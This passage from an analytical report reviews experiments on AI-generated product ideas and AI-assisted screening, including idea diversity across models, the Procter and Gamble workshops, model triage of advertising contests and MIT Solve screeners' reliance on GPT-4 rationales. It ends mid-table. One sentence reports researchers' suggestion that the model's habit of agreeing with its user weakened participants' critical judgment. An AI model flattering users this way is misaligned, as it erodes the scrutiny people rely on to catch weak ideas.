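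GPT-4's ideas covered a narrower range of subjects in this experiment, but the spread in purchase intent was about the same in all three pools. Quality therefore still varied enough to make it worth searching many ideas for the best.

Students' ideas in the areas that GPT-4 left empty were less popular on average. A student idea's purchase intent fell by about 3 points for every additional 0.1 of distance from the nearest GPT-4 idea. Distance explained only about 8% of the variation, so it would be a poor reason to reject any particular idea. Still, the result suggests that a company loses less by missing these areas than the diversity figures alone imply, as long as purchase intent is a fair measure of ideas that people find strange.

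### Ways to restore variety

Terwiesch and colleagues tried newer models and several changes to the prompt. They measured idea diversity as 1 minus the average similarity, using 100 ideas from each source.

| Source of the ideas | Idea diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, writing as randomly chosen students | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
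| Gemini Pro 2.0 (February 2025) | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, revising its drafts to make them differ | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary brief (August 2024) | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, ordinary brief (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, making each idea bolder twice | 0.575 |
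| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |

Most later models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4. However, OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newer models in the test, produced the least varied ideas among them, with a disproportionate number of desk organisers. Companies in late 2026 use models newer than any of these, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one. Because newer models were not consistently better, companies have reason to check each new model on their own brief.

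Pooling ideas from four vendors gave a result statistically indistinguishable from the students' and barely better than that of GPT-4 Turbo alone. The practical advantage of pooling is that a company doesn't need to find out in advance which model keeps proposing desk organisers.

Prompts with random personas worked best. The researchers gave GPT-4o a different persona for each batch, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Random constraints, such as a product that must fold flat into an envelope, also helped. Putting a random Shakespeare sonnet before the request made almost no difference, so random additions seem to help only when they relate to the task.

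Stranger prompts were not reliably better. Personas such as a time traveller or a sentient cloud produced less varied ideas than personas of ordinary students with different lives. The best constraints were extreme but possible, such as requiring the product to work at the summit of Mount Everest. Impossible constraints, such as requiring it to run on happiness, helped less.

The instruction to make ideas bolder backfired. GPT-4o revised each idea twice and added scents to many of them. A reviewer who saw only one scented product might think it original, and would need to see the rest of the pool to notice that adding a scent was the model's standard way of making an idea bolder.

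The human-picked problems are the most relevant case for a company that wants to keep people involved. The researchers gave GPT-4o a student idea, asked for ten other solutions to the same need, and picked one of the ten at random. This raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.739. Personas did slightly better without any human ideas, so human direction is apparently not the only way to get variety.

These comparisons measure only diversity. Terwiesch and colleagues did not collect purchase intent for the newer models or the altered prompts. A persona that leads the model to less familiar ideas could also lead it to ideas that fewer people want to buy, as the students' more distant ideas suggest.

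### Coverage from 100 to 1,000 ideas

Since extra ideas cost almost nothing, a company could accept the repetition and generate more. Terwiesch and colleagues examined whether a larger pool eventually includes ideas similar to those people had. For each of the 200 student ideas, they found the closest idea in a pool from GPT-4o and measured the distance between the two ideas' embeddings, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

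| | 100 GPT-4o ideas | 1,000 GPT-4o ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a student idea to its closest match | 0.546 | 0.478 |
| Distance for the hardest student idea to match | 0.762 | 0.711 |

Coverage kept improving with no sign of levelling off. But generating ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only about 12%, and the most isolated student idea stayed nearly as isolated as before. If people do the screening, they have to read ten times as many ideas for a modest gain in coverage.

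The researchers describe the result as approaching human-level coverage, but they can't establish this without knowing how closely another 100 or 1,000 human ideas match the original 200. GPT-4o would already have caught up if a second class of students also had an average distance of 0.48, but would still be far behind if that class managed 0.30. The measure also ignores any useful AI ideas that were unlike the students' ideas.

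### The Procter and Gamble experiment

The student ideas were not tied to a company, a budget or a product line. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a field experiment in which Procter and Gamble employees worked on real problems from their own business units, such as oral care and grooming. The journal version covers 791 professionals. An earlier working paper reported 776 participants, the number who also completed the surveys after the task.

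The researchers ran one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Those with AI had an hour of training first. Participants could propose new products, packaging, communication or ways of selling in shops. Everyone wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal.

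Human experts with backgrounds in business and technology graded the proposals from 1 to 10 for overall quality. They worked independently, with no time limit, and did not know who had written a proposal or whether AI had helped. Each proposal received more than three grades on average. The effects below are in standard deviations of the grades for people who worked alone without AI.

| | Proposals | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share rated in the top 10% |
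|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised the average by about 0.15, which could be due to chance. Pairs with AI were the only group clearly more likely than lone workers without AI to reach the top 10%, though they were not clearly ahead of pairs without AI. AI raised grades for novelty but made no significant difference in feasibility.

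The two experiments used different tasks and judges, and professionals guided the model at Procter and Gamble. These differences may explain why the novelty result there seems to conflict with the Wharton finding that AI ideas were slightly less novel. As in the Wharton experiment, the AI-assisted proposals at Procter and Gamble were more similar to one another than the unassisted ones.

These graders were experts, so their grades are relevant to the fluency dispute. The researchers argue that polished writing does not explain the results. Among participants without AI, longer proposals did not get better grades, and adjusting for typing errors barely changed the estimates. AI also improved the five initial ideas, before anyone had developed a full proposal.

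That evidence is helpful but indirect. People working alone wrote 381 words on average without AI and about 886 with it, so finding no length effect among the shorter proposals doesn't show how graders respond to proposals more than twice as long. The initial ideas could also contain AI wording. A stronger test would have AI rewrite the unassisted proposals and send both versions to the experts, as Terwiesch and colleagues did with consumers. These experts also had unlimited time, while a screener with two minutes per idea may rely more on how well it reads.

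### The person who prompts is the first reviewer

Someone decides which of the model's suggestions to keep before a proposal reaches a panel. *The Cybernetic Teammate* provides two kinds of evidence about how carefully people do this.

The first is retention, the share of sentences in the final proposal that the AI tool had produced. The researchers counted a sentence as AI text if it was at least 90% similar to one in the tool's output, and they excluded wording that came from the participants' own prompts. Results clustered at the extremes, with a substantial share of participants submitting proposals that were more than 75% AI text and a smaller but noticeable group keeping none.

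High retention shows that these people did little line editing, but they may still have thought about the content. Someone could reject four drafts, submit the fifth unchanged and have a retention of 100%. An oral care specialist could correct the working life of a toothbrush head from three months to two, and the sentence would probably still count as AI text because only one word changed. Participants could also put their expertise into the prompt and let the tool write it up.

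Zero retention is just as ambiguous. A participant may have used the tool only to test their own ideas, as the researchers suggest for this group. But a participant who retyped the tool's first idea in their own words without examining it would also score zero. The final text doesn't show which suggestions people rejected or which errors they caught, and a company would need to know both to measure scrutiny.

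More informative evidence comes from checking whether people picked their best idea. Each participant or pair chose one of five initial ideas, and the researchers checked whether it had the highest quality score. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time and participants with AI about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. People with AI therefore still exercised some judgment, but apparently less well.

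The researchers suggest that the model's habit of agreeing with its user may have weakened critical thinking, and that people may find it harder to judge ideas they have not fully worked through themselves. They regard the loss as modest. AI had raised the quality of all five ideas, so the ones participants chose with AI were still better than those chosen without it.

For a screening panel, though, this means that in roughly 63% of the AI-assisted cases the strongest of the five ideas never became a proposal. The panel would have no record of these false rejections, because they happen before its review begins. Asking people to also submit one sentence on each idea they didn't choose would reveal some of them, but would give reviewers more to read.

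### Confidence and the amount of AI help

At Procter and Gamble, participants with AI produced better proposals than people who worked alone without it, but were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%. In *Human–AI synergy*, Cristofaro and Giardino report nearly the opposite for heavy users. They ran their experiment at an Italian university in March 2025 with 123 people who make product development decisions at their companies. Participants had 90 minutes to propose improvements to a modular cleaning device from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

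One group worked without AI, one used ChatGPT for up to 15 exchanges and one used it for 16 or more. Three experts rated each idea for originality and feasibility. Participants rated their own ideas on a seven-point scale, and the researchers converted the experts' three-point ratings to the same scale. They measured overconfidence as the gap between the participants' ratings and the experts'.

| | Ideas per person | Originality | Overconfidence |
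|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Up to 15 exchanges | 12.3 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| 16 or more exchanges | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

Cristofaro and Giardino conclude that moderate use of AI is best and advise managers to cap the number of exchanges. The published numbers are too inconsistent to support a cap. The originality score is supposed to be the sum of the experts' ratings across a participant's ideas, with at least 1 point per idea, so a group that averaged 12.3 ideas could not have an average score of 6.2. The conclusion is still plausible, since a person who keeps prompting may stop evaluating the answers.

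The overconfidence figures have a similar problem. The table's means and the standard deviation of 0.1 in each group imply an F statistic (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of about 2,000, but the paper reports 19. The group without AI also worked on paper while the others worked online, so AI was not the only difference between them.

The Procter and Gamble result is stronger because the experiment had over six times as many participants and its reporting is more consistent. But it compares people with and without access to AI, and the researchers did not vary how much anyone used it. Heavy use could still make people overconfident even if access, on average, does not.

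## Letting a model sort the pile: 74,436 advertising ideas

The participants at Procter and Gamble chose among five ideas, but an advertising contest open to the public can bring in hundreds. A company can reduce the reading through triage, in which a model sorts the ideas to decide which ones a person reads and in what order.

*Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* (Yang, Borah and colleagues, 2025) studies triage using data from a crowdsourcing platform whose experts had evaluated 74,436 ideas in 153 contests for major advertisers, or about 487 ideas per contest. The paper estimates that a model could cut the experts' evaluation effort by 28.4%. Most of the saving comes from making better use of the experts' own ratings, and only a small part from a language model.

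### Experts rate and clients choose

On this platform, internal experts rate the submissions and send a small set on for further review. The client who sponsors the contest makes the final choice. Experts and clients can disagree, for example when an expert loves a joke that the client thinks is wrong for the brand.

The platform therefore has a record of what its experts thought of past ideas and which ones clients picked. Kireyev, Timoshenko and Yang (2020), in *Scaling Human Effort in Idea Screening and Content Evaluation*, had already used ratings from past contests to find the best submissions in new contests with less human effort. Yang and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past ratings and client selections and combined it with a language model's output.

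The simplest way to combine several experts' ratings is to average them. A trained model can instead learn to weight each expert's rating by how much it helps predict the client's choice. The best weights depend on more than how often each expert agrees with clients. Kireyev and colleagues point out that two experts whose votes are equally correlated with clients' choices may add very different amounts of information to the ranking.

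An invented example shows why. Three experts rate advertising ideas for the folding heel. In past contests, each expert's ratings correlated at 0.4 with clients' choices. Experts A and B have nearly the same taste, so their ratings correlate at 0.9 with each other but only 0.1 with C's. Once the model has A's rating, B's adds little information. A linear regression would give A and B about a quarter of the weight each and C about half.

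| Advertising idea | A | B | C | Plain average | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wedding guest dances until morning | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| A commuter folds her heels and catches the bus | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| A father buys a pair for his daughter's graduation | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| A museum displays ordinary heels as relics | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.67 | 3.25 |

Reweighting moves the commuter idea to first place and the museum idea from fourth to third. A client who sees only the top three ideas now sees the museum idea instead of the one about the father.

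In this example, the plain average correlates with clients' choices at 0.53 and the reweighted score at 0.55. Averaging only A and C gives 0.54, so the platform could stop asking B, cut its rating work by a third and still get a slightly better ranking than the plain average gives.

*HybridEval* (Mesbah, Arous and colleagues, 2023) took a related approach with crowd workers. It estimates each worker's reliability and bias while also learning from the text of the ideas. It outperformed the methods it was compared with and needed significantly less training data from experts.

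### How much the language model added

Yang and colleagues write that "of this reduction, 3.8% is directly attributable to the LLM output", which can be read in two ways. Suppose the experts' work takes 1,000 hours, so the full system saves 284. If the 3.8% is in percentage points of the original effort, the language model accounts for 38 of those hours. If it is a share of the reduction, which is the literal reading, the model accounts for about 11. Either way, at least 246 of the 284 hours come from better weighting of the experts' scores.

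The language model made more difference to the number of experts the platform needs. With it, five out of ten could become redundant, compared with three with machine learning alone. This is compatible with the small saving in effort. In the folding heel example, a language model with the same taste as A and B would barely improve the ranking while they were on the panel, but it could replace both.

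The experts the language model could imitate best were not necessarily the worst performers, so a platform that dismisses them may lose some of its best judges. It would also lose the ratings it needs to check whether the model still agrees with them, for example after the vendor releases a new version.

All these figures come from contests that the experts had already rated. Experts could work differently in live use. For example, an expert who learns that a model gives their ratings little weight might rate less carefully.

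### Screening out ideas by their wording

Before language models were good enough to rate ideas, researchers tried simpler text measures. Bell, Pescher and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Help in Ideation?*, tested several on 4,191 ideas from 21 contests. The innovation company Hyve had run the contests for clients such as Lufthansa, Volkswagen and DHL, asking the public for future products, services or business models. This evidence is therefore closer to product screening than the advertising data is.

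Experts, usually from the client company, rated every idea and made a shortlist of 12 to 30, from which a jury of 5 to 10 people picked the winners. Bell and colleagues counted an idea as good if the experts shortlisted it. They used 14 predictors, mostly from three theories about what makes ideas good, and a method called LASSO, which drops predictors that add little. They trained each model on 20 contests and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every contest.

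| Predictor | What it measures | Share of all ideas removed | Share of good ideas lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word colocation | Balance of familiar and unusual word combinations, compared with web pages on the topic | 28% | 8% |
| Topic atypicality | How far the idea's topics are from those of the other entries | 29% | 11% |
| Inspiration redundancy | How much the people the contributor exchanges comments with also comment on one another's ideas | 24% | 9% |
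| Word atypicality | How little the idea's vocabulary overlaps with that of the other entries | 40% | 13% |
| Word count | Length | 40% | 15% |
| All 14 predictors | | 44% | 14% |

Hyve's director said clients would accept losing 15% of the good ideas to remove a quarter of the pile, or 30% to remove half. Each row shows the cutoff that did best against that standard. In a contest with 200 ideas, 20 of them good, the model with all the predictors would remove 88 ideas, including about three good ones. Good ideas would make up about 15% of those left for the experts, up from 10%.

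The model was much less safe for the very best ideas, and could remove only 12% of the pile before it lost a contest winner. Bell and colleagues also built a two-step version that removed about 21% without losing any first-place winner. But they chose its first step after trying more than 3,000 combinations of predictors and thresholds on the same contests, so the two-step version would probably do worse on new ones.

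Counting words worked almost as well as the more elaborate measures. The formula for word atypicality helps explain why. It divides the number of different words an idea shares with the other entries by the number of different words in all of them together, then subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the other entries use 5,000 different words. An idea with 50 different words, all of them among those 5,000, scores 1 − 50/5,000 = 0.99. An idea with 200 such words scores 0.96. The shorter idea counts as more atypical even though neither contains an unusual word.

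Length is a useful clue when people write the ideas themselves, because someone who writes three paragraphs has usually thought about the problem longer than someone who writes one line. A language model can turn one line into three paragraphs in seconds. Bell and colleagues warn that contributors could beat a word count rule by padding their entries, and a contributor who uses a chatbot might do so without trying. A company should therefore not expect to remove 44% of an AI-generated pool while losing as few good ideas.

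Experts' ratings from some of the contests also suggest that the text measures reflect how well an idea is explained more than how inventive it is. Word atypicality correlated at −0.31 with the ratings for communication and −0.19 with those for sales potential, but only −0.07 with those for innovativeness.

Bell and colleagues then tried the models on a new contest with 2,947 ideas for a consumer goods company. The company's experts shortlisted 54 and chose five to fund. Hyve's experts, who didn't know about those choices, picked 1,125 ideas they considered good. The 62% they rejected included four of the five funded ideas. A model using only word atypicality could remove 62% of the ideas without losing any of the five, and one using only word count could remove 67%.

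The comparison is weaker evidence against Hyve's experts than it looks, because they were judging which ideas were good, not predicting which five the company would fund. With only five funded ideas, chance also plays a large part. Someone who rejected 62% of the ideas at random would reject at least four of those five about 37% of the time.

The models' result is harder to attribute to luck, since random rejection would keep all five less than 1% of the time. But the researchers could see where the funded ideas ranked, while a manager has to pick the cutoff in advance. In the earlier 21 contests, the word atypicality model rejected a winner after removing only 12% of the ideas. In *Smarter Idea Selection* (2026), an article for managers, Bell and colleagues recommend rejecting fewer ideas in new fields, where an oddly worded idea may start a new product category.

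### How well language models judge ideas

A language model can respond to what an idea means, so it should have an advantage over a word count. How accurate it looks depends on whether researchers compare its judgments with experts' opinions or with what happened later.

*Ideation Arena* (2026) makes the first comparison, for research proposals. In double-blind pairwise comparisons, 105 active researchers cast more than 6,000 votes. Fourteen language models then judged proposals and matched the experts' preferences on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, with most in the low to mid 60s. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three of the 14 models exceeded 60%.

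If the experts' votes measured quality perfectly, these results would imply a correlation between score and quality of about 0.3 for the weakest model and 0.65 for the strongest, using the same normal model as for human reviewers earlier. But experts disagree with one another, so even a perfect judge of quality would not match all of their votes.

There is less evidence on advertising. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares language models' campaign ideas for 100 brands, uses marketing and advertising professionals as raters. It warns that model judges can have their own systematic preferences and drift away from those of experts.

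Models can also give higher scores than human reviewers do. In *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (2024), GPT-4 rated ideas for relevance, innovation and insightfulness on the same scale as human reviewers. It gave far more 5s than experts or novices did, and far fewer 1s and 2s. Adding a point to every score would let more ideas past a fixed cutoff but leave their order unchanged. The order becomes less useful when many scores bunch at the top. If 60 out of 100 ideas get a 5, a reviewer can't tell from the ratings which of the 60 to read first. Asking the model to compare ideas in pairs avoids this problem.

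Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, also found that ChatGPT gave higher scores than people did when rating drawings, mathematical solutions and short texts by professionals from creative industries. Adding ChatGPT to a panel of four human judges kept the panel's internal consistency within the usual range for expert panels, even with the least consistent of 20 ChatGPT runs. However, each task had only about ten works, and judges can agree about a work and still be wrong.

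The second comparison needs a real outcome that nobody knew when the model made its prediction. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter and had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project. Each language model then compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons per model, and predicted which would raise more money.

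| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 and its better variants | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Best of three MBA-trained investors | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 |

Gemini put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor. Csaszar and colleagues also found that neither pooling several evaluators nor combining models with people did better than the best model alone.

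That is much stronger support for model triage than agreement with a panel, but it rests on 30 projects. The gap between Gemini and the combined managers is clear, but the one between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The researchers also identified the best model only after seeing the results, while a company has to choose one beforehand. Reputation would have been a poor guide, since the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models despite strong results on common benchmarks.

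Predicting how much money a campaign will raise is also different from screening early ideas, because these projects already had a team, a list of features and a public campaign. A model could gain some accuracy just by recognising expensive products, since a thousand buyers of a 3D printer bring in more money than a thousand buyers of a phone stand.

Still, the Kickstarter results suggest that when a model agrees with experts 65% of the time, some of the disagreement may come from the experts' mistakes. Csaszar and colleagues note that high agreement, in turn, could mean only that the model and the experts share the same biases.

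### Past decisions and later outcomes

Shared bias is a particular danger when a company trains a model on its own past decisions. Suppose an advertiser has nearly always chosen ideas with celebrities in them. The model will rank celebrity ideas higher and give more weight to experts who like them. The advertiser then chooses from the top of the ranking, and that choice is added to the training data for the next round.

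The model can also make the preference harder to notice. When a panel member says that the company never buys ads without a famous face, a colleague can object, but a score of 3.2 in a spreadsheet looks like a measurement of quality. If a reviewer runs out of time before reaching the lower half of the list, those ideas are rejected without anyone deciding to reject them. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their models and the experts may share biases, such as a liking for clear and detailed descriptions. They therefore claim only that the models can help experts do what they would otherwise do themselves.

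How much this matters depends on what the screen is for. The advertising platform gets paid to find ideas its clients will choose, so predicting their taste is close to its goal. A shoe company, by contrast, wants to know what customers will buy, and its product committee's past choices are only a rough guide to that.

Defenders of these models can reply that the panel had the same taste before anyone trained a model on it. A simple model may even expose that taste. If half the weight falls on one expert, or if length predicts success almost as well as everything else combined, a manager can see this and ask whether it makes sense. Finding out why a language model gave an idea a low score is much harder.

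Training on sales or returns instead of past decisions, as De Freitas and colleagues recommend, helps with one kind of error much more than the other. Suppose the shoe company has sales figures for 38 conventional products and two with moving parts, and that each had a 40% chance of succeeding. There is a 36% chance that both products with moving parts failed. If they did, a model trained on these figures could learn that moving parts don't sell and rank the folding heel near the bottom. The company would then launch no more products of this kind, so it would never get the sales figures that could correct the model.

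If both products had succeeded by luck (a 16% chance), the model would rank ideas with moving parts too high. The company would launch more such products, many would fail, and those failures would enter the training data. More years of sales data can therefore correct false passes but not false rejections.

Kickstarter avoids part of the problem because the public decides on every live project, including those an investor would have turned down. The data still leave out people who gave up before starting a campaign. Bell and colleagues say the ideal test would be to develop every idea and see how it sells, but that this would be far too expensive. A cheaper option is to send a small random sample of the ideas the model rejected to human reviewers and concept tests, which gives the company some evidence about the good ideas it is missing.

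## Screening with AI recommendations: the MIT Solve experiment

A company can also have people review every entry, with a model suggesting a decision on each one. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this arrangement with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds ventures working on social problems. They measured how much an AI recommendation changed reviewers' decisions, and whether reviewers followed the recommendation more often when it came with a written rationale.

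MIT Solve runs yearly competitions called Global Challenges, which drew more than 2,200 applications in 2024. Staff screen out about half of them, outside judges choose finalists from the rest, and the finalists pitch to a panel. The experiment covered only the first screen. Human applicants sent in the submissions, and Lane and colleagues don't report whether any applicants used AI to write them. The submissions were also further along than the product ideas in earlier sections, because MIT Solve expects applicants to have at least a prototype.

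### How the experiment worked

The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 submissions to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Between April and June 2024, 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions on them. Of these screeners, 72 were experts: 20 MIT Solve staff members and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 included 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 people from a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates.

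Screeners checked five criteria and rejected a submission that failed any of them:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The solution is at least at the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the challenge question.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough that an outside reviewer should take the time to read and score it.

MIT Solve's regular screeners told the researchers they consider the second, third and fourth criteria objective and the other two matters of opinion.

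GPT-4 judged each of the 48 submissions on five criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion, or 240 prompts in total. Each prompt included one submission that had passed and one that had failed the year before. The model wrote out its reasoning and then estimated, as a percentage, how likely the submission was to meet the criterion. A submission had to reach 75% on all five criteria to pass. Lane and colleagues chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. GPT-4 passed 20 submissions and rejected 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

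The prompt was also strict and included the instruction to "make sure you let no solution not clearly meeting the criterion pass". When the AI rejected a submission that a screener would have passed, it may therefore have been applying the tougher standard the organisers had asked for rather than making a mistake.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order, and judged between 5 and 15 submissions in each. In one condition, they saw no recommendation. In the "black box AI" condition, they saw whether the AI had passed or failed the submission on each criterion. The "narrative AI" condition added a rationale of around 200 words for each criterion. In all three conditions, a clock counted down from two and a half minutes. Screeners could always read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even those without recommendations had some help from AI.

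### How far the recommendation moved decisions

| | No recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners agreed with the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI rejected | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Agreed when the AI passed | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Submissions the screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The first column is the baseline for the other two, and its 54% agreement rate is only slightly above chance. If a screener who passes 68% of submissions and a model that passes about 40% decided independently, they would agree about 46% of the time.

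Most of the disagreement came from leniency. In interviews, screeners said people often give a submission the benefit of the doubt when they have no clear objective reason to reject it. At a pass rate of 68%, this leniency would send the outside judges far more submissions than MIT Solve wanted them to read.

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with the AI by 22 points when the AI rejected a submission and by 10 points when it passed one. The larger rise doesn't by itself show that rejections had more influence, because screeners already agreed with most of the passes and fewer of them could be persuaded. The following table adjusts for this by dividing each change by the share of screeners who disagreed without seeing the recommendation. It uses the pass rates from the simplest model Lane and colleagues report and treats the net change as if nobody moved away from the AI's view.

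| The AI's recommendation | Disagreed without seeing it | Share of these won over by the recommendation | Share won over with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 22% | 47% | 47% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 41% | 56% | 48% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 76% | 27% | 42% |

By this measure, a recommendation to pass was about as persuasive as a recommendation to reject on objective grounds. But screeners mostly ignored recommendations to reject on subjective grounds unless they came with a rationale.

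### What the rationale added

The rationale made no detectable difference when the AI passed a submission or rejected it on objective criteria. When the AI rejected a submission on subjective criteria, the recommendation alone lowered screeners' pass rate by 20 percentage points, and the recommendation with a rationale lowered it by 32 (p = 0.006 for the difference).

This pattern makes sense because screeners can usually tell from the application whether a team has built a prototype. They have no similar way to check whether a submission deserves an outside reviewer's time, so a confident paragraph from the AI can sway their decision.

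Later versions of the paper emphasise asymmetric compliance, meaning that screeners were especially likely to follow the AI when it advised rejection. One proposed cause is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. That bias alone doesn't fit the figures well, because it should also have made rationales for objective rejections more effective. But the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because the AI passed only submissions that met all five criteria. That left no passes on subjective grounds alone to compare with the subjective rejections.

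Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found that screeners followed the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. That consistency is a poor reason for confidence, because five rationales that agree may look like separate opinions even though they came from one model reading the same application five times.

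The rationales also ran to around 200 words for each of five criteria. Reading them all at an ordinary pace would take about four minutes, which was longer than the time limit. Yet screeners took about as long with rationales as without them, so any time they spent on the AI's text left less time for something else, most likely reading the application.

Lane and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how strongly the AI affected experts and non-experts. On subjective rejections, the recommendation alone lowered the experts' pass rate by about 12 percentage points, and adding a rationale increased the drop to about 27. For non-experts, the drops were 23 and 34 points. The one clear difference appeared when the AI recommended a pass and gave a rationale. Non-experts then passed about 16 points more submissions than without AI, while experts passed only about 3 points more, which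 could be chance. Experts were already more willing to pass these submissions, so their pass rate had less room to rise.

### What the mouse clicks show

In three of the four groups, the researchers recorded how often screeners clicked while judging each submission. They treated clicks as a sign of engagement and concluded that screeners who engaged more with the AI's objective rejections were more likely to override them, especially when the AI gave a rationale.

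That summary is easy to misread, because screeners who clicked more were generally *less* likely to pass a submission, even when they had a rationale. The gap between screeners with and without AI changed with the number of clicks. The paper's table gives coefficients from a linear probability model, although its text converts these into odds. Taken as linear effects, the coefficients imply that a screener with a rationale who clicked five times was about 32 percentage points less likely to pass an objectively rejected submission than an unaided screener who clicked as often, and that this gap disappeared at 15 clicks.

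The pattern reversed for subjective rejections. Among screeners who saw only the recommendation, the AI's influence grew from about 14 points at five clicks to about 37 points at 15. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant among those who also saw a rationale. Lane and colleagues suggest that people look for the reason themselves when they see only a "fail" on a subjective criterion, but accept the AI's rationale when they get one.

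This is plausible, but clicks are a crude measure. They don't show what anyone read, and the researchers did not assign people to click more or less. A screener may click a lot because an application is confusing, and then reject it for the same reason. Requiring reviewers to open every tab would not necessarily make their decisions more careful.

### Did screening get better?

To test whether following the AI was a good idea, the researchers had MIT Solve judges rate the 48 submissions in a separate exercise. Each judge rated six submissions on fit with the challenge, innovation, feasibility and potential impact. If screening works, submissions that screeners pass should have higher ratings than those they reject. The table shows that gap, calculated from the coefficients Lane and colleagues report. The average ratings were mostly between 3 and 4.

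| Gap in judges' ratings between passed and rejected submissions | No recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened the gap. Lane and colleagues write that the recommendation alone did better than the recommendation with a rationale, but the two columns differ by at most 0.07, which is too little to show that either did better. All 3,002 decisions also depend on the same 48 sets of ratings, so even the advantage over unaided screening is less certain than one would expect from that many decisions.

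All the figures in the tables above come from the paper under its original title. Harvard Business School first issued it as a working paper in August 2024, and Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) presented a short conference version. The conclusions were mild at first and became sharper over the next two years. The early ones were that AI could standardise decisions on objective criteria, that rationales strongly influenced decisions on subjective criteria, and that human oversight remained crucial for the subjective decisions.

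In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues interpret the same 3,002 decisions as evidence of an "oversight paradox", in which explanations meant to strengthen human judgment made people rely on the AI more. They report a 19% increase in agreement, which matches the 19-percentage-point difference between 54% and 73%. They also report that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening, and that rationales increased compliance without improving quality. They add, more cautiously, that rationales may lead screeners to reject unconventional submissions with high potential.

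The 2026 version's conclusion about rationales is more negative. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations without explanations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". She reports that rationales substantially increased false rejections, measured against an independent expert panel. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the same version, adds that the panel had four experts and that false passes fell. Neither account gives the size of either change.

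In both versions, the recommendation alone helped and the rationale added nothing to quality. Screeners with rationales still did better than screeners with no AI in the 2025 version, but apparently not in the 2026 version.

A different measure could explain the change. The original version compares average ratings, while the 2026 version classifies each decision as right or wrong. If a screener becomes stricter and rejects many weak submissions along with a few good ones, both the average rating of what passes and the number of false rejections can rise. For MIT Solve, a false rejection is much more serious than a false pass, because it ends the application, while a false pass takes up some of an outside judge's time.

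In the 2026 coverage, Wright and Okoone also describe the 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, but nearly half were the undergraduates, who took part for course credit. Okoone reports that people accepted 67% of the AI's recommendations overall, but that average includes the screeners who never saw a recommendation.

### Were the screeners rubber-stamping?

Screeners overrode 27% of the AI recommendations that came without a rationale and 25% of those that came with one. Even when they saw a rationale, they passed about 44% of the submissions that the AI had rejected on subjective criteria.

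The reviewers may still have checked less carefully. Decisions can improve even as checking gets worse if the AI is right more often than the reviewers. In an invented example, the AI is right on 80 of 100 submissions.

| | Reviewer right where the AI is right (80) | Reviewer right where the AI is wrong (20) | Total right | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 52 | 13 | 65 | 59% |
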